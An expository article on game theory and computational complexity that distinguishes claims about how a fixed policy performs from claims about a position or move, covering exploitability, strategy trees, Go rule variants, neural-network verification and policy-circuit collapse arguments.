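# Claims about a fixed AI policy and claims about a position or task

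## Two claims that one lost game separates

In game theory and artificial intelligence, a policy is a rule that gives a player's or system's next action in every situation it can face. A chess program is a policy, and so is the advice "always take one". A policy is fixed if it does not change during testing. A policy claim is about how one fixed policy performs against everything it may face, for example "this program never loses". A position claim is about a situation or task itself, regardless of who acts in it, for example "this move is best" or "White wins from here".

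Claims about a program and claims about a move need different evidence. One recorded loss refutes "this program never loses", but refuting "this move is best" generally takes a strategy that answers every reply, which a single game does not provide. People easily confuse the two claims, as when someone concludes that a move must be good because a strong program plays it. The distinction matters for AI because an overseer may have to approve a frozen system in one case and a single action, plan or answer in another. A very small game is enough to show the difference.

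### The four-stone game

Four stones lie on a table. Two players take turns, each removing one or two stones, and whoever takes the last stone wins.

Suppose the first player takes two. Two stones remain, the opponent takes both, and the game is over. Now suppose the first player takes one, leaving three. The opponent must leave either two stones or one, and in both cases the first player can take everything that is left. So taking one wins, and it is the only first move that does. The plan behind it fits in three lines:

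```
4 stones: take 1, leaving 3
├─ opponent takes 1, leaving 2: take 2 and win
└─ opponent takes 2, leaving 1: take 1 and win
```

This is a strategy tree, a plan that gives one side a single move at each of its turns and has a branch for every reply the other side could make.

The policy "always take one" opens with the winning move. If the opponent also takes one each time, the pile goes from four to three, two, one and nothing, and the opponent wins by taking the last stone. This loss disproves the claim that the policy never loses from four stones. It doesn't affect the claim that taking one is the winning first move, which the tree above proves.

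The policy made its mistake at the second turn, when two stones were left and it took one instead of both. The same policy wins against an opponent who replies by taking two, so a tester who met only such opponents would see a perfect record.

Ferguson's lecture notes, *Game Theory*, analyse games of this sort backwards from the end, sorting positions into those where the player about to move can force a win and those where the player who has just moved can. Every position in the first group has at least one move into the second, and every move from the second group leads into the first. When players take one or two stones per turn, the winning moves are those that leave the opponent a multiple of three. *A Brief Conversation About Subtraction Games* (Larsson and Saha, 2024) describes the same rule in the children's game "21", where the second player wins by answering one with two and two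 with one.

### "For all" and "there is"

Ferguson's "at least one move" and "every move" are the whole logical difference between the claims. Let r be the opponent's reply to the opening move and m the first player's next move. Three stones are on the table, and the first player wins exactly when r and m together clear them. Then:

- Taking one wins: *for all* r *there is* an m such that r + m = 3.
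- "Always take one" never loses: *for all* r, r + 1 = 3.

The top line is true because m can depend on r. The bottom line is false when r is one. In the bottom line, the policy has already fixed m, so the first player has no choice left and the words "there is" no longer appear.

In a longer game, the position claim that the player to move can force a win means that there is a move such that for every reply there is a move such that for every reply, and so on until the game ends. Logicians call this pattern quantifier alternation. The policy claim is that the given policy wins, or at least does not lose, against every sequence of replies. Its only quantifier is "for every", so one sequence of replies that beats the policy is enough to refute it.

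An exploit is a sequence of moves, or a rule for choosing them, that makes a fixed policy fail. If the policy involves no chance, a list of moves is enough. Anyone with a copy of the policy can work out its replies in advance, so an opponent gains nothing by adapting during play. For example, the list "one, one" defeats the policy "always take one".

The two sorts of evidence also differ greatly in size. Suppose the opponent has b possible replies in each round and the game lasts d rounds after the opening move, where a round is one reply and the answer to it. The strategy tree has b^d branches and specifies 1 + b + b² + ... + b^d moves for the winner. A record of one game contains 2d + 1 moves. With four stones, b is 2 and d is 1, so the tree has two branches and specifies three moves, and the record of a game that follows it also has three moves. With 301 stones, the winner takes one and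 then answers a hundred replies. The tree has 2^100 branches, about 10^30, while the record of any one game has at most 301 moves.

The formula gives the size of a tree that lists every case separately. Repeated positions and general rules can make the tree far smaller. In the stone game, the one-line rule "leave a multiple of three" replaces it entirely. It doesn't follow that a game like chess has anything comparable.

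### What follows from what

A position is won if the player to move can force a win, and lost if the opponent can. Some inferences between the two claims are sound. If a policy never loses from a position, that position is not lost, because from a lost position the opponent has a strategy that beats every policy. In a game without draws, the position must then be won, and the policy's first move is a winning move. If draws are possible, this shows only that the player to move can avoid losing.

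It also follows that the label "never loses" is false for any policy that starts from a lost position. A player facing three stones will lose to correct play whatever rule they follow.

Much less follows in the other direction. If a position is won, some policy wins from it, but this doesn't support the claim that a particular policy does. A proof that the position is won may not even supply a winning policy. Ferguson gives the example of Chomp, which is played on a rectangular board of squares. Each move removes a square together with everything above it and to the right, and whoever takes the poisoned bottom-left square loses. The first player can force a win on any board of more than one square. Suppose instead that the second player could always win. Then they would have a winning answer even if the first player opened by removing only the top-right corner. But that answer would have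 removed the corner anyway, so the first player could have opened with it, reached the same position and won. Demaine and Hearn (2001), in *Playing Games with Algorithms*, call this argument strategy stealing and note that it does not show what the winning strategy is.

A loss refutes the policy claim for the position where the game began. It does not show that this position was bad, since a player can lose from a won position by playing badly. It also does not show which move was wrong. In the lost four-stone game, the policy moved twice, taking one stone each time. The first move was the only good move available and the second was a blunder, but the loss alone does not show which was which. To find the mistake, an analyst has to settle a series of position claims by working out whether each position along the way was won or lost. The policy must have made a mistake if the starting position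 was won, but it may have made none if that position was lost.

Ferguson's exercises contain a less obvious case. Players take turns turning over cards numbered from one to six, with four cards of each number, and add the values to a running total. Whoever pushes the total above 31 loses. The game resembles a stone game with 31 stones and up to six taken at a time, in which the first player should open with three and then answer each card with one that brings the pair to seven. This rule loses to an opponent who keeps choosing four. The first player answers with three each time until the total reaches 28, when another three would win but all four threes are gone. If the first player then turns over a one or a two, the opponent can reach 31 exactly, and anything larger goes over. Ferguson notes that the first player can still win from the start with optimal play. The lost game shows that the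 rule can fail, but it does not by itself show whether the opening three was already a mistake or the first mistake was a later three.

Wins are no more reliable as a guide to moves. Larsson and Saha give a sample game with ten stones in which players may take two or five. The first player takes five, the second takes two, and the first takes two and wins, because the one remaining stone is too few for a legal move. The first player should have opened by taking two, leaving eight. Taking five was a losing move because the second player could have taken the remaining five and won at once, but the second player missed this.

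### Best response and exploitability

The standard way to measure how badly a policy can fail is to play it against a best response, the policy that does best against that particular opponent. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) point out in *Approximate Exploitability* that once one player's policy is fixed, the game becomes a single-agent problem, because the other player faces an environment that reacts in a set way. A best response is specific to the policy it was built to beat and may play poorly against others.

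Exploitability is how much more a best response wins against a policy than perfect play would allow. Write v* for the result a player can guarantee with perfect play, and v(π, b(π)) for the result that the policy π gets against its best response b(π). Then the exploitability of π in that player's seat is

v* − v(π, b(π)).

A win scores 1 and a loss scores 0. From four stones, the first player can guarantee a win, so v* is 1. "Always take one" scores 0 against its best response, so its exploitability is 1, the highest possible. From three stones, perfect play by the opponent beats every policy, so v* is 0 and every policy for the player to move has exploitability 0. A recorded loss therefore always refutes "never loses", but it demonstrates exploitability only if the starting position was not already lost.

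Timbers and colleagues show that researchers can measure exploitability without first solving the game, by adding up a policy's shortfalls in both seats. In a game where one side's gain is the other's loss, the two values of perfect play sum to a known constant, so only the best responses remain to be computed. An exact best response requires a search through the whole game tree, which is out of reach for Go. Researchers instead train an approximate best response, and whatever it gains above the value of perfect play is a lower bound on exploitability. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, did this against the Go program KataGo. Their adversary beat KataGo at superhuman settings in more than 97% of games but lost to amateurs.

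In games that end in a win or a loss, exploitability can't distinguish some strong policies from weak ones. Timbers and colleagues compare a strong chess program that one clever line of play can beat with a program that always resigns. Both are maximally exploitable, but nobody would call them equally good at chess. The researchers propose also measuring how hard the exploit is to learn, for instance by how much training the attacker needs. Exploitability is the right measure for a claim that a policy never fails, but a claim about how often it will fail against ordinary opponents needs other evidence.

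### Witnesses and complexity classes

A witness is evidence that settles a claim and that someone can check by a stated procedure. The record of the lost game is a witness against "always take one never loses". To check it, someone replays the moves, confirms that the policy would have made the moves attributed to it, and checks who took the last stone. The strategy tree is a witness for "taking one wins". A witness is short if its length and checking time grow at most polynomially with the problem's size n, meaning no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³.

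Complexity theory studies how such resource requirements grow. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, Aaronson (2011) contrasts polynomial growth with exponential growth such as 2^n, and compares the gap between them to the difference between reading a 400-page book and reading every possible book of that length. The class P consists of the problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time. Four other classes matter for the two claims, and all of them consist of yes-or-no questions.

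- **NP** contains the questions for which every "yes" has a short witness. "Does this Sudoku have a solution?" is one, since a filled-in grid is easy to check even if it was hard to find. Barrington and Maciel (2000), in *Proofs, Games, and Alternation*, present NP in these terms, as the statements that a prover can make a sceptical verifier accept.
- **coNP** is the mirror image: every "no" has a short witness. "Is this Sudoku impossible?" belongs here, because one filled-in grid refutes it.
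- **PSPACE** contains the questions that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. A program can explore a huge tree this way by following one branch at a time and reusing the memory.
- **EXPTIME** contains the questions that a computer can answer in exponential time.

P lies inside both NP and coNP, which lie inside PSPACE, which lies inside EXPTIME. A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and every other problem in the class translates into it in polynomial time. A complete problem is therefore among the hardest in its class. Demaine and Hearn note that a PSPACE-complete game has no polynomial-time solution unless P equals PSPACE, which almost nobody expects but nobody has ruled out. Every algorithm for an EXPTIME-complete game takes exponential time in the worst case, whether or not P equals PSPACE.

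A game can involve many alternations and still be easy to solve. The claim that a player can force a win from n stones alternates between "there is a move" and "for every reply" until the game ends, but anyone can check it by dividing n by three and looking at the remainder. Hardness results concern families of games in which no such shortcut works for every position.

Complexity theorists also ask how the computation needed grows with n, so their theorems about Go apply to the whole family of n by n boards, for ever larger n. A 19 by 19 board has a fixed number of possible positions, about 10^172 by the estimate Wang and colleagues cite, and a table listing the right move in each would answer any question about it in a fixed amount of time. Nobody could build such a table, but the theory treats any fixed amount of time as constant, however large. The 19 by 19 board therefore illustrates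 these complexity classes without being an instance of them, and how hard it is to settle a claim about a particular position on it depends on that position and the methods available.

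## How hard each claim is to prove and to refute

Finding an exploit for a fixed policy is a one-player problem, like a sliding-block puzzle, while a claim about a position still involves two players. Complexity theorists have classified both puzzles and two-player games, and we can use their results to compare how hard the two tasks are.

### The constraint-logic table

Demaine and Hearn compare puzzles and games using constraint logic, a family of games played on a network of arrows. Each arrow has a weight of one or two, three arrows meet at each junction, and the arrows pointing into a junction must always have a total weight of at least two. A move reverses one arrow without breaking this rule. The aim is to reverse a particular arrow.

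The junctions work like logic gates. In an AND junction, two light arrows meet a heavy one, and the heavy arrow can point outwards only if both light ones point inwards. In an OR junction, three heavy arrows meet, and one can point outwards if at least one of the others points inwards. Researchers show that a board game is hard by building such junctions out of its pieces. *Saving the Queen is hard* (2026) does this for the board game Hive.

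In the one-player version a single player reverses arrows. In the two-player version each player owns some of the arrows and they take turns. A game is bounded if its length is at most polynomial in the size of the board, and otherwise it is unbounded. *Acyclic Constraint Logic and Games* (2016) describes a bounded version in which each arrow may reverse only once, so the number of arrows limits the number of moves. Demaine and Hearn give the complexity of deciding whether a player can reach the target:

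| | Bounded length | Unbounded length |
|---|---|---|
| One player | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Two players | PSPACE-complete | EXPTIME-complete |

Policy claims belong in the top row, because "does this policy have an exploit?" is a one-player question. "This policy never loses" is the same question with yes and no swapped, so it is coNP-complete in bounded games. In unbounded games it is PSPACE-complete, because PSPACE is defined by memory use and swapping the answers doesn't change the class. Position claims belong in the bottom row.

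A policy claim is no harder than the table indicates if the policy chooses each move in polynomial time and remembers at most a polynomial amount about the game so far. It is also no easier in general, because adding a second player who can only pass turns any puzzle into a two-player game. The policy "always pass" then has an exploit exactly when the puzzle has a solution.

*Beyond NP* (Fortnow, 2005) explains why adding a second player makes a problem so much harder to solve. Chandra, Kozen and Stockmeyer proved that polynomial time with unlimited alternation between "there is" and "for every" has exactly the power of PSPACE, and that polynomial memory with the same alternation has the power of EXPTIME.

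Nobody has proved that NP differs from PSPACE, or PSPACE from EXPTIME, so the widely held belief that position claims are harder than policy claims is still a conjecture in both columns. Position claims in unbounded games are the only ones known to require exponential time.

### Why "never loses" is in coNP

For a bounded game, let p(n) be the greatest number of moves it can last on a board of size n. Suppose a deterministic policy needs at most t(n) steps to choose a move and applying the rules to one move takes at most s(n) steps, where p, t and s are polynomials.

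If the policy can lose, some list of at most p(n) opponent moves makes it lose. A checker can play the game from the opening position, running the policy on its turns and taking the opponent's moves from the list, to confirm that each listed move is legal and that the policy loses. This takes at most p(n) × (t(n) + s(n)) steps, which is polynomial. If the policy cannot lose, no list passes the check. So "this policy can lose" is in NP, and its complement, "this policy never loses", is in coNP.

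The proof uses all three assumptions. The list is short because the game is bounded, and the checker can feasibly run the policy because it is fast. The policy is also deterministic, so the checker gets the same replies as the opponent did, which a random policy would not guarantee.

A simple game shows that deciding the claim is also as hard as any problem in coNP. The game uses a logical formula in n variables. The opponent sets each variable in turn to true or false, while the other player can only pass. The opponent wins if the finished assignment makes the formula true. The policy "always pass" therefore never loses exactly when no assignment satisfies the formula, and deciding that is coNP-complete. This policy is about as simple as possible, so all the difficulty comes from the number of things the opponent might do. Unless NP equals coNP, some policies that never lose have no short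 proof of it.

*Go under Chinese Rules with a Succinct Game History* (Bläser and Czerner, 2026) describes a version in which the players take turns setting variables, one trying to make the formula true and the other trying to prevent it. Deciding who can force a win is PSPACE-complete. Suppose the formula has two variables and is true exactly when they differ. The opponent, who wants the formula true, sets the first variable, and the policy sets the second. The policy "always write false" loses if the opponent writes "true", so a single entry refutes it. The second player can still win from this position by copying the first entry. In a longer formula, a fast policy makes each variable it sets a function of the earlier ones, so the opponent only has to find winning values for the remaining variables.

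The difficulty also depends on the number of alternations. Fortnow describes the polynomial hierarchy, a series of classes between NP and PSPACE with one level for each fixed number of alternations. But a claim about a few moves on an ordinary board is easy. A Go player on an n by n board has at most n² + 1 options per turn, so a program can list all the continuations four moves deep in polynomial time. A claim about a fixed number of moves can be hard only if a single move has a huge number of possible values, as when a player writes out a whole assignment at once.

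### A neural network as a one-move game

The simplest bounded game of this kind lasts one round. An opponent chooses an input, the policy answers, and a rule determines whether the answer is acceptable. Checking a neural network against a specification has this form, because it means finding out whether any input in an allowed range produces a forbidden output. Many networks are built from ReLU nodes, each of which outputs the weighted sum of its inputs if that sum is positive and zero otherwise.

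*Reluplex* (Katz and colleagues, 2017) introduced a program for checking such networks and argued that the problem is NP-complete. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2021) found gaps in the proof and repaired them. One gap was that Katz and colleagues used the violating input itself as the witness. Inputs are real numbers, and the proof did not rule out that every violating input has too many digits to write down. Sälzer and Lange instead use a list of which ReLU nodes are on and which are off, which needs only one bit per node. Once these states are fixed, the network only computes weighted sums, and linear programming can find a violating input in polynomial time if there is one.

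The hardness proof is the formula game again, compressed into a single move. Small groups of nodes imitate NOT and OR, and the forbidden output corresponds to a satisfied formula. The inputs can be any numbers from zero to one, however, so the construction has to exclude the fractions. For each input x, Sälzer and Lange add a part that computes

z = max(0, ½ − x) + max(0, x − ½) − ½,

which is zero only when x is zero or one, and require z to be zero. They show that the problem remains NP-hard for networks with one layer and one output. The opposite claim, that no input violates the specification, is coNP-complete, as *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* (2024) shows for several robustness properties.

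Running a network repeatedly, with each output fed back as the next input, doesn't make the problem harder as long as the number of rounds is bounded. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) unrolls such a network into a single deeper one and shows that checking is NP-complete even when each layer has only four nodes.

### "This move wins" and "this move is best"

In general, "this move wins" is no easier to settle than "this move is best", even though it involves no comparison with other moves. We can put a turn with only one legal move before any position of a hard two-player game where the opponent is to move. That one legal move wins exactly if the opponent is lost in the position that follows. A method for settling "this move wins" would therefore settle every such position.

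"This move is best" is just as hard. It is at least as hard because, if the player is given an extra move that wins at once, any other move is best exactly when it also wins. It is no harder because a program can work out the result of each available move in turn, reusing the same memory, and then compare them. Both claims are PSPACE-complete for bounded games and EXPTIME-complete for unbounded ones.

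Refuting "this move wins" takes a strategy tree for the opponent, showing that they can avoid losing after the move whatever the player does next. Refuting "this move is best" generally takes two trees, one showing that another move guarantees a certain result and one showing that the opponent can hold the player below that result after the supposedly best move. A lost game that began with the move doesn't provide either of these trees.

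*Solving Go under Positional Superko* (Kharma and Schintke, 2026) uses strategy trees as proofs in a program that solves small Go boards. For claims about a position, a refutation is as large as a proof. Unless NP equals PSPACE, position claims in bounded games do not in general have short proofs or short refutations. Individual cases can still be easy. If a chess move lets the opponent mate in one, the mating move refutes the claim that the first move wins.

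### When the exploit is too long to write down

In chess, pieces can move back to where they came from, so without a drawing rule a game could go on forever. *Toward a General Complexity Theory of Motion Planning* (Demaine, Hendrickson and Lynch, 2020) studies puzzles in which a robot can pass through the same device many times and may need exponentially many moves to reach its goal. An exploit can also require a very large number of moves.

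Suppose a row of n lamps starts dark. On each turn, the opponent presses a button and the policy switches the lamps to show the next binary number. The opponent wins when every lamp is lit. This takes seven presses with three lamps and 2^100 − 1, or about 10^30, with a hundred. At a billion presses a second, the hundred-lamp game would last about 40 trillion years. The policy loses that game, but it is too long for anyone to record or replay.

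"Keep pressing the button" fully describes this exploit, and anyone who understands how the lamps count can see that it works. But unless NP equals PSPACE, some losing policies in unbounded games have no short witness that they lose, whether a list of moves or an argument.

The question is still in PSPACE. Demaine and colleagues give the argument for puzzles, and it also applies to a fixed policy. A program stores only the current board and the policy's memory, guesses each opponent move, and overwrites both with their new values. By Savitch's theorem, a program can do the same without guessing, using at most the square of the memory.

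A recorded loss is as convincing in an unbounded game as in a bounded one, since the loss was short enough to record. A failed search is weaker evidence in an unbounded game, because a tester who tries a thousand moves of play against a policy learns nothing about exploits that need a million.

Unbounded games also widen the gap between "never loses" and "wins". *Saving the Queen is hard* counts infinite play as a draw, so a policy that shuffles its pieces back and forth for ever would never lose, but it would make no progress towards winning.

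### Go under different ko rules

In Go, two players place stones on the points of a grid and remove enemy stones that they have completely surrounded. Captures reopen points, so an earlier position can return. The smallest case is a ko, in which the players could take turns capturing a single stone forever. All the usual rule sets forbid immediate recapture in a ko, but they differ on longer cycles. Japanese rules allow them, and a game with three kos at once can end without a result. The written Chinese rules forbid any move that recreates an earlier whole-board position, a rule players call superko.

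Demaine and Hearn report the two classic results on deciding who wins from a given Go position on an n by n board. Lichtenstein and Sipser proved the problem PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in PSPACE, using positions in which no ko arises. Robson then used kos to prove it EXPTIME-complete under Japanese rules. Even a question about one part of the board can be hard. Crâşmaru and Tromp showed that it is PSPACE-complete to decide whether a ladder, a running series of capture threats, ends in a capture.

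Superko makes every game finite, though not short. Bläser and Czerner give an upper limit of 2 × 3^(n²) + 1 moves on an n by n board. Superko also makes the game's history part of the position, because a move that is legal after one history may be illegal after another. Kharma and Schintke found that this can change the score. On an empty 4 by 7 board with perfect play on both sides, Black wins by 28 points under a simple ko rule but by only 12 under superko.

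Keeping track of an exponentially long history can take exponential memory. The corresponding class, EXPSPACE, contains EXPTIME. Bläser and Czerner collect the results for checkers and chess, where a change of drawing rule moves the same game between classes:

| Game on an n by n board | Draw after a polynomial number of moves without progress | Repetition allowed | No position may repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
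| Checkers | PSPACE-complete | EXPTIME-complete | EXPSPACE-complete |
| Chess | PSPACE-complete | EXPTIME-complete | EXPSPACE-complete |
| Go | (not a rule of Go) | EXPTIME-complete, Japanese rules | PSPACE-hard and in EXPSPACE, exact class open |

Robson proved the no-repetition results for checkers and chess in 1984 and noted that his method did not work for Go. His earlier proof for Japanese rules doesn't help either, because everything that changes on the board in that proof happens in kos, and Demaine and Hearn point out that in such cases the game stays in EXPTIME even with superko.

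Bläser and Czerner made the first progress in four decades by changing the input, which in their version includes the board and a circuit that computes whether a given position has already occurred in the game. The circuit can be small even if the history is exponentially long. They prove that Go with the history encoded this way is EXPSPACE-complete. The question is still open when the history is an explicit list or when the input is the board alone.

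The result for policies also depends on the rules. Under Japanese rules, "this fast policy never loses" is in PSPACE if the policy's memory is polynomial. Under superko, a policy must track which positions have occurred to play legally, so polynomial memory may not be enough and the argument above does not apply. The choice of rules makes no difference for one recorded game, because the record contains the game's history.

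### Length, checking and finding

The definition of NP limits how long a witness can be and how long it can take to check, but not how long it can take to find, which is usually the hard part.

*Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) describes 45 networks for an aircraft collision-avoidance system, each with 300 ReLU nodes. A witness that one of them breaks a rule is a pattern of 300 bits recording which nodes are on, and one linear program can check it. The obvious way to prove that a network never breaks the rule is to try all 2^300 patterns, about 10^90. Reluplex instead ignores the ReLU conditions at first and splits into cases only when it must, and it verified various properties of these networks. The worst case therefore can't be used to predict how long a particular network will take.

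Worst-case hardness limits what a general method can guarantee. For a network with ℓ layers and d inputs, simple enumeration has a running time with (ℓ − 1)d in the exponent. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) shows that this is essentially the best possible under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard conjecture that deciding whether a formula can be satisfied takes exponential time in the worst case. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) describes the resulting choice between a complete tool, which settles every case but may take exponential time, and a faster one, which relies on approximations and leaves some cases undecided.

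The three costs compare as follows in the worst case:

| Witness | Length | Time to check | Time to find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losing line against a fast policy, bounded game | Polynomial | Polynomial | Exponential with known methods |
| Losing line against a fast policy, unbounded game | Up to exponential | Grows with the line | Exponential with known methods |
| Strategy tree for a position, bounded game | Up to exponential | Grows with the tree | Exponential with known methods |
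| List of winning moves for every position that can arise, unbounded game | Up to exponential | Grows with the list | Exponential, by proof |

A strategy can also be written as a short program instead of a tree. Checking the program may still take as much work as checking the tree, because "this program always wins from here" is itself a claim about a fixed policy.

Whoever reports an exploit has already done the work of finding it, and others need only replay it to confirm it. When a report says that a search found no exploit, readers can only judge how thorough the search was or run another one themselves, unless the search was complete and produced a proof.

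## Proving a claim about a position by handing over a strategy

Someone who claims that a position is won can support the claim by handing over a policy that wins from it. The policy supplies the winning side's moves, so the checker only has to determine whether any sequence of replies beats the policy. This turns the claim about the position into a claim about the policy. An overseer can do something similar with an AI agent by fixing its later behaviour before approving its next action.

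In a bounded game, handing over a fast, deterministic policy moves the check from PSPACE, the bottom row of the constraint-logic table, to coNP, the top row. Objecting also becomes easier, because an objector needs only a list of replies that beats the policy rather than a strategy for the opponent.

However, such a list does not refute the claim about the position, and a claimant whose policy fails can offer a better one. The claimant must also find a policy short enough to hand over.

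The claimant may need two policies to prove that a move is best. Suppose the claim is that a certain move leads to a draw and that no other move does better. The player's policy must avoid losing after that move. The opponent's policy must avoid losing from the original position, whatever the player tries. The checker can test each policy separately.

### From many alternations to one

A position claim alternates between the player's moves m and the opponent's replies r:

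*there is* m₁ *such that for all* r₁ *there is* m₂ *such that for all* r₂ ... the player wins.

Now let the policy be a circuit, a network of AND, OR and NOT gates that takes the position and the game so far as input and outputs a move. The claim that a circuit of limited size wins has the form

*there is* a circuit C *such that for all* r₁, r₂, ..., C wins.

C now contains all the player's choices, so only one alternation remains. Questions of this form belong to the class Σ₂ if C and the replies have polynomial length and a program can check the result of one game in polynomial time. Σ₂ is on the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, along with its mirror image Π₂, whose questions begin with "for all". NP and coNP make up the first level.

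A winning circuit proves that the position is won. The converse would require every won position to have a winning circuit of polynomial size, which would have drastic consequences. Suppose that, for some polynomial q, every won position of size n in the formula game has a winning circuit with at most q(n) gates.

1. Take any question in PSPACE. The formula game is PSPACE-complete, so a program can translate the question in polynomial time into a position that is won exactly when the answer is "yes".
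2. If the position is won, some circuit with at most q(n) gates beats every sequence of replies.
3. If the position is not won, the opponent has a strategy that beats every policy, so every circuit loses to some sequence of replies.
4. The answer is therefore "yes" exactly when there is a circuit with at most q(n) gates that wins against all replies. That is a Σ₂ question.
5. So PSPACE lies inside Σ₂. Since Σ₂ also lies inside PSPACE, the two are equal. Swapping "yes" and "no" turns Σ₂ into Π₂ and leaves PSPACE unchanged, so Π₂ equals them too, and so does every higher level of the hierarchy.

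Complexity theorists call this a collapse, and most expect the levels of the hierarchy to all be different. If they are right, for every polynomial q some won positions have no winning circuit with q(n) gates. The argument doesn't show which positions these are.

A similar argument works for unbounded games. A program with polynomial memory could try every small circuit in turn and check whether each one wins. If every won position had a small winning circuit, this program would decide who wins, and EXPTIME would equal PSPACE.

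### Two circuits playing each other

The formula game has no draws, so under the same assumption the opponent would have a small winning circuit in every position the player cannot win. Each side could then submit a circuit, and a referee could play the two against each other in a single game. *S_2^p ⊆ ZPP^NP* (Cai, 2001) studies contests of this kind, in which two rival provers each submit one proof and the prover who is right has a proof that no rival proof can beat.

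Cai shows that a randomised program with a solver for NP questions can settle such a contest without error, in polynomial time on average. For circuits, the program builds up a list of the player's circuits. At each stage it uses the solver to check whether any opposing circuit beats every circuit on the list. If none does, the position is won. If only a few do, the program checks them one by one. If there are more, it samples them and looks for a new circuit for the player that beats the whole sample. If no such circuit exists, the position is lost. Any circuit it finds is added to the list and very probably beats at least half of the opposing circuits that were still unbeaten, so the list stays short.

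The program can therefore establish that a position is won without finding a circuit that wins from it. It may have only a list of circuits where some opponent can beat each one, but no single opponent beats them all.

### The Karp-Lipton theorem

The collapse argument resembles Karp and Lipton's theorem that if circuits of polynomial size can solve NP-complete problems, the polynomial hierarchy collapses to its second level. In *Circuit Complexity and the Polytime Hierarchy*, Beame and Sabharwal (2004) give a proof that starts from a Π₂ question, which is whether for every y there is a z such that y and z pass some quick test. This is a one-round game in which the opponent plays y and the player answers with z.

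By assumption, a small circuit can tell whether the first few bits of an answer can be extended to a full answer that passes. A procedure can use this circuit to build z one bit at a time and then run the test on the result. Because the same circuit works for every y, the original question can be rewritten with "there is" at the front, as "there is a circuit such that for all y the procedure finds a z that passes". This puts the question in Σ₂. A faulty circuit can't cause a false "yes", because the procedure tests every answer it builds.

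Karp and Lipton assume one circuit for all formulas of a given size, and their conclusion concerns the polynomial hierarchy. The argument about games allows a different circuit for each position. It also collapses PSPACE, because the circuit replaces the player's choices in every round. Neither argument requires a method for finding the circuits. Beame and Sabharwal point out that small circuits exist even for some undecidable problems.

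*Strategy-Stealing is Non-Constructive* (Bodwin and Grossman, 2019) describes a short game in which a winning strategy exists but can be hard to find. The first player presents a circuit that outputs 0 or 1. The second player wins by naming an input for which it outputs 1. If they fail, the first player wins by naming one, and if both fail, the second player wins. With perfect play the second player always wins, because they can name such an input if one exists, and if none exists, both players fail. But the first player can pick a secret input and build the circuit around it using a one-way function, which is easy to compute and hard to reverse. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, a second player limited to polynomial time will not find an input that works, and the first player wins by revealing the secret one.

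### Hard to find, but possibly short

Winning policies don't have to be long just because they are hard to find, as Liberatore (2011) argues in *On Polynomial Sized MDP Succinct Policies*. For example, whether a computer program will halt is undecidable, but the answer is a single bit. Finding values that satisfy a formula is NP-complete, even though the solution is only as long as the list of variables. The collapse argument compares how hard it is to settle the position with how hard it is to check a policy, so it doesn't rely on the difficulty of finding a policy alone.

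A counting argument doesn't prove that winning policies are long either. Beame and Sabharwal give Shannon's proof that most yes-or-no functions of n bits need circuits with about 2^n/n gates, because there are far more functions than small circuits. But a player needs only one winning policy, there may be very many, and the policies that win a game with short rules are not typical functions.

Liberatore studies Markov decision processes, in which a single agent acts, each action has random effects, and states carry rewards. A description of such a process can be much shorter than a list of its states. For example, one sentence can describe a process with ten coins and an action for tossing each one, but a full table of its probabilities has 10 × 2^20 entries, about ten million. Liberatore therefore represents processes and policies as circuits. He proves that if every process had an optimal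 policy of size polynomial in the size of its description and the number of steps, then NP would have polynomial-size circuits, and by the Karp-Lipton theorem the polynomial hierarchy would collapse.

The proof builds a process in which acting optimally requires solving NP-complete problems:

- Chance first draws a logical formula in n variables, piece by piece.
- The agent then declares the formula satisfiable or unsatisfiable.
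- Chance finally draws a random value for each variable.

Declaring "unsatisfiable" earns 2 in every case. Declaring "satisfiable" earns 2^(n+1) if the random values satisfy the formula and 1 if they do not. If no values satisfy it, "satisfiable" earns only 1, so "unsatisfiable" is better. If exactly one of the 2^n assignments satisfies it, the expected reward for "satisfiable" is

(2^n − 1)/2^n × 1 + 1/2^n × 2^(n+1) = 3 − 1/2^n,

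which is more than 2. With three variables it is 2.875, and further satisfying assignments raise it. The optimal policy therefore declares "satisfiable" exactly when the formula is satisfiable. Since the same process can produce every such formula in n variables, a small circuit for its optimal policy would decide satisfiability for all of them.

### Evaluating a plan and asking whether one exists

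*The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Planning* (Littman, Goldsmith and Mundhenk, 1998) compares two problems about reaching a goal when actions have random effects. Plan evaluation is the problem of deciding whether a given plan reaches the goal with more than a required probability. Plan existence is the problem of deciding whether any plan of a certain form and size does.

In one example, the task is to build a sand castle. Digging produces a moat half the time. Building the castle succeeds with probability 1/2 if there is a moat and 1/4 if there isn't. The fixed plan "dig, dig, build" has a moat by the end with probability 3/4, so it succeeds with probability 3/4 × 1/2 + 1/4 × 1/4 = 0.4375. A plan that digs up to three times but stops as soon as there is a moat succeeds with probability 0.46875 and uses fewer actions on average. This plan is acyclic, meaning that it can react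 to what happens but never returns to an earlier step. A looping plan that keeps trying until the castle stands eventually succeeds with probability 1.

The complexity of both questions depends on the kind of plan. PP is the class of majority questions, such as whether more than half of all assignments satisfy a formula. NP^PP contains the questions that a program can settle by guessing a short answer and checking it with the help of a PP solver. For domains described by yes-or-no variables, the results are:

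| Plans allowed | Evaluating a given plan | Deciding whether a good plan exists |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | (not considered) | EXPTIME-complete |
| Any size, but polynomially many actions | (not considered) | PSPACE-complete |
| Looping, polynomial size | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Acyclic, polynomial size | PP-complete | NP^PP-complete |

Littman and colleagues describe a general pattern behind most of their results. If evaluation is in a class C, existence is in NP^C, because a program can guess a plan and then evaluate it. For looping plans, existence stays in the same class as evaluation, because a program with polynomial memory can try all the plans of polynomial size one after another. Handing over a circuit in a bounded game fits the same pattern. Evaluation is in coNP, because the policy has to succeed against every reply instead of against enough random outcomes,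 so existence is in NP^coNP, which equals Σ₂.

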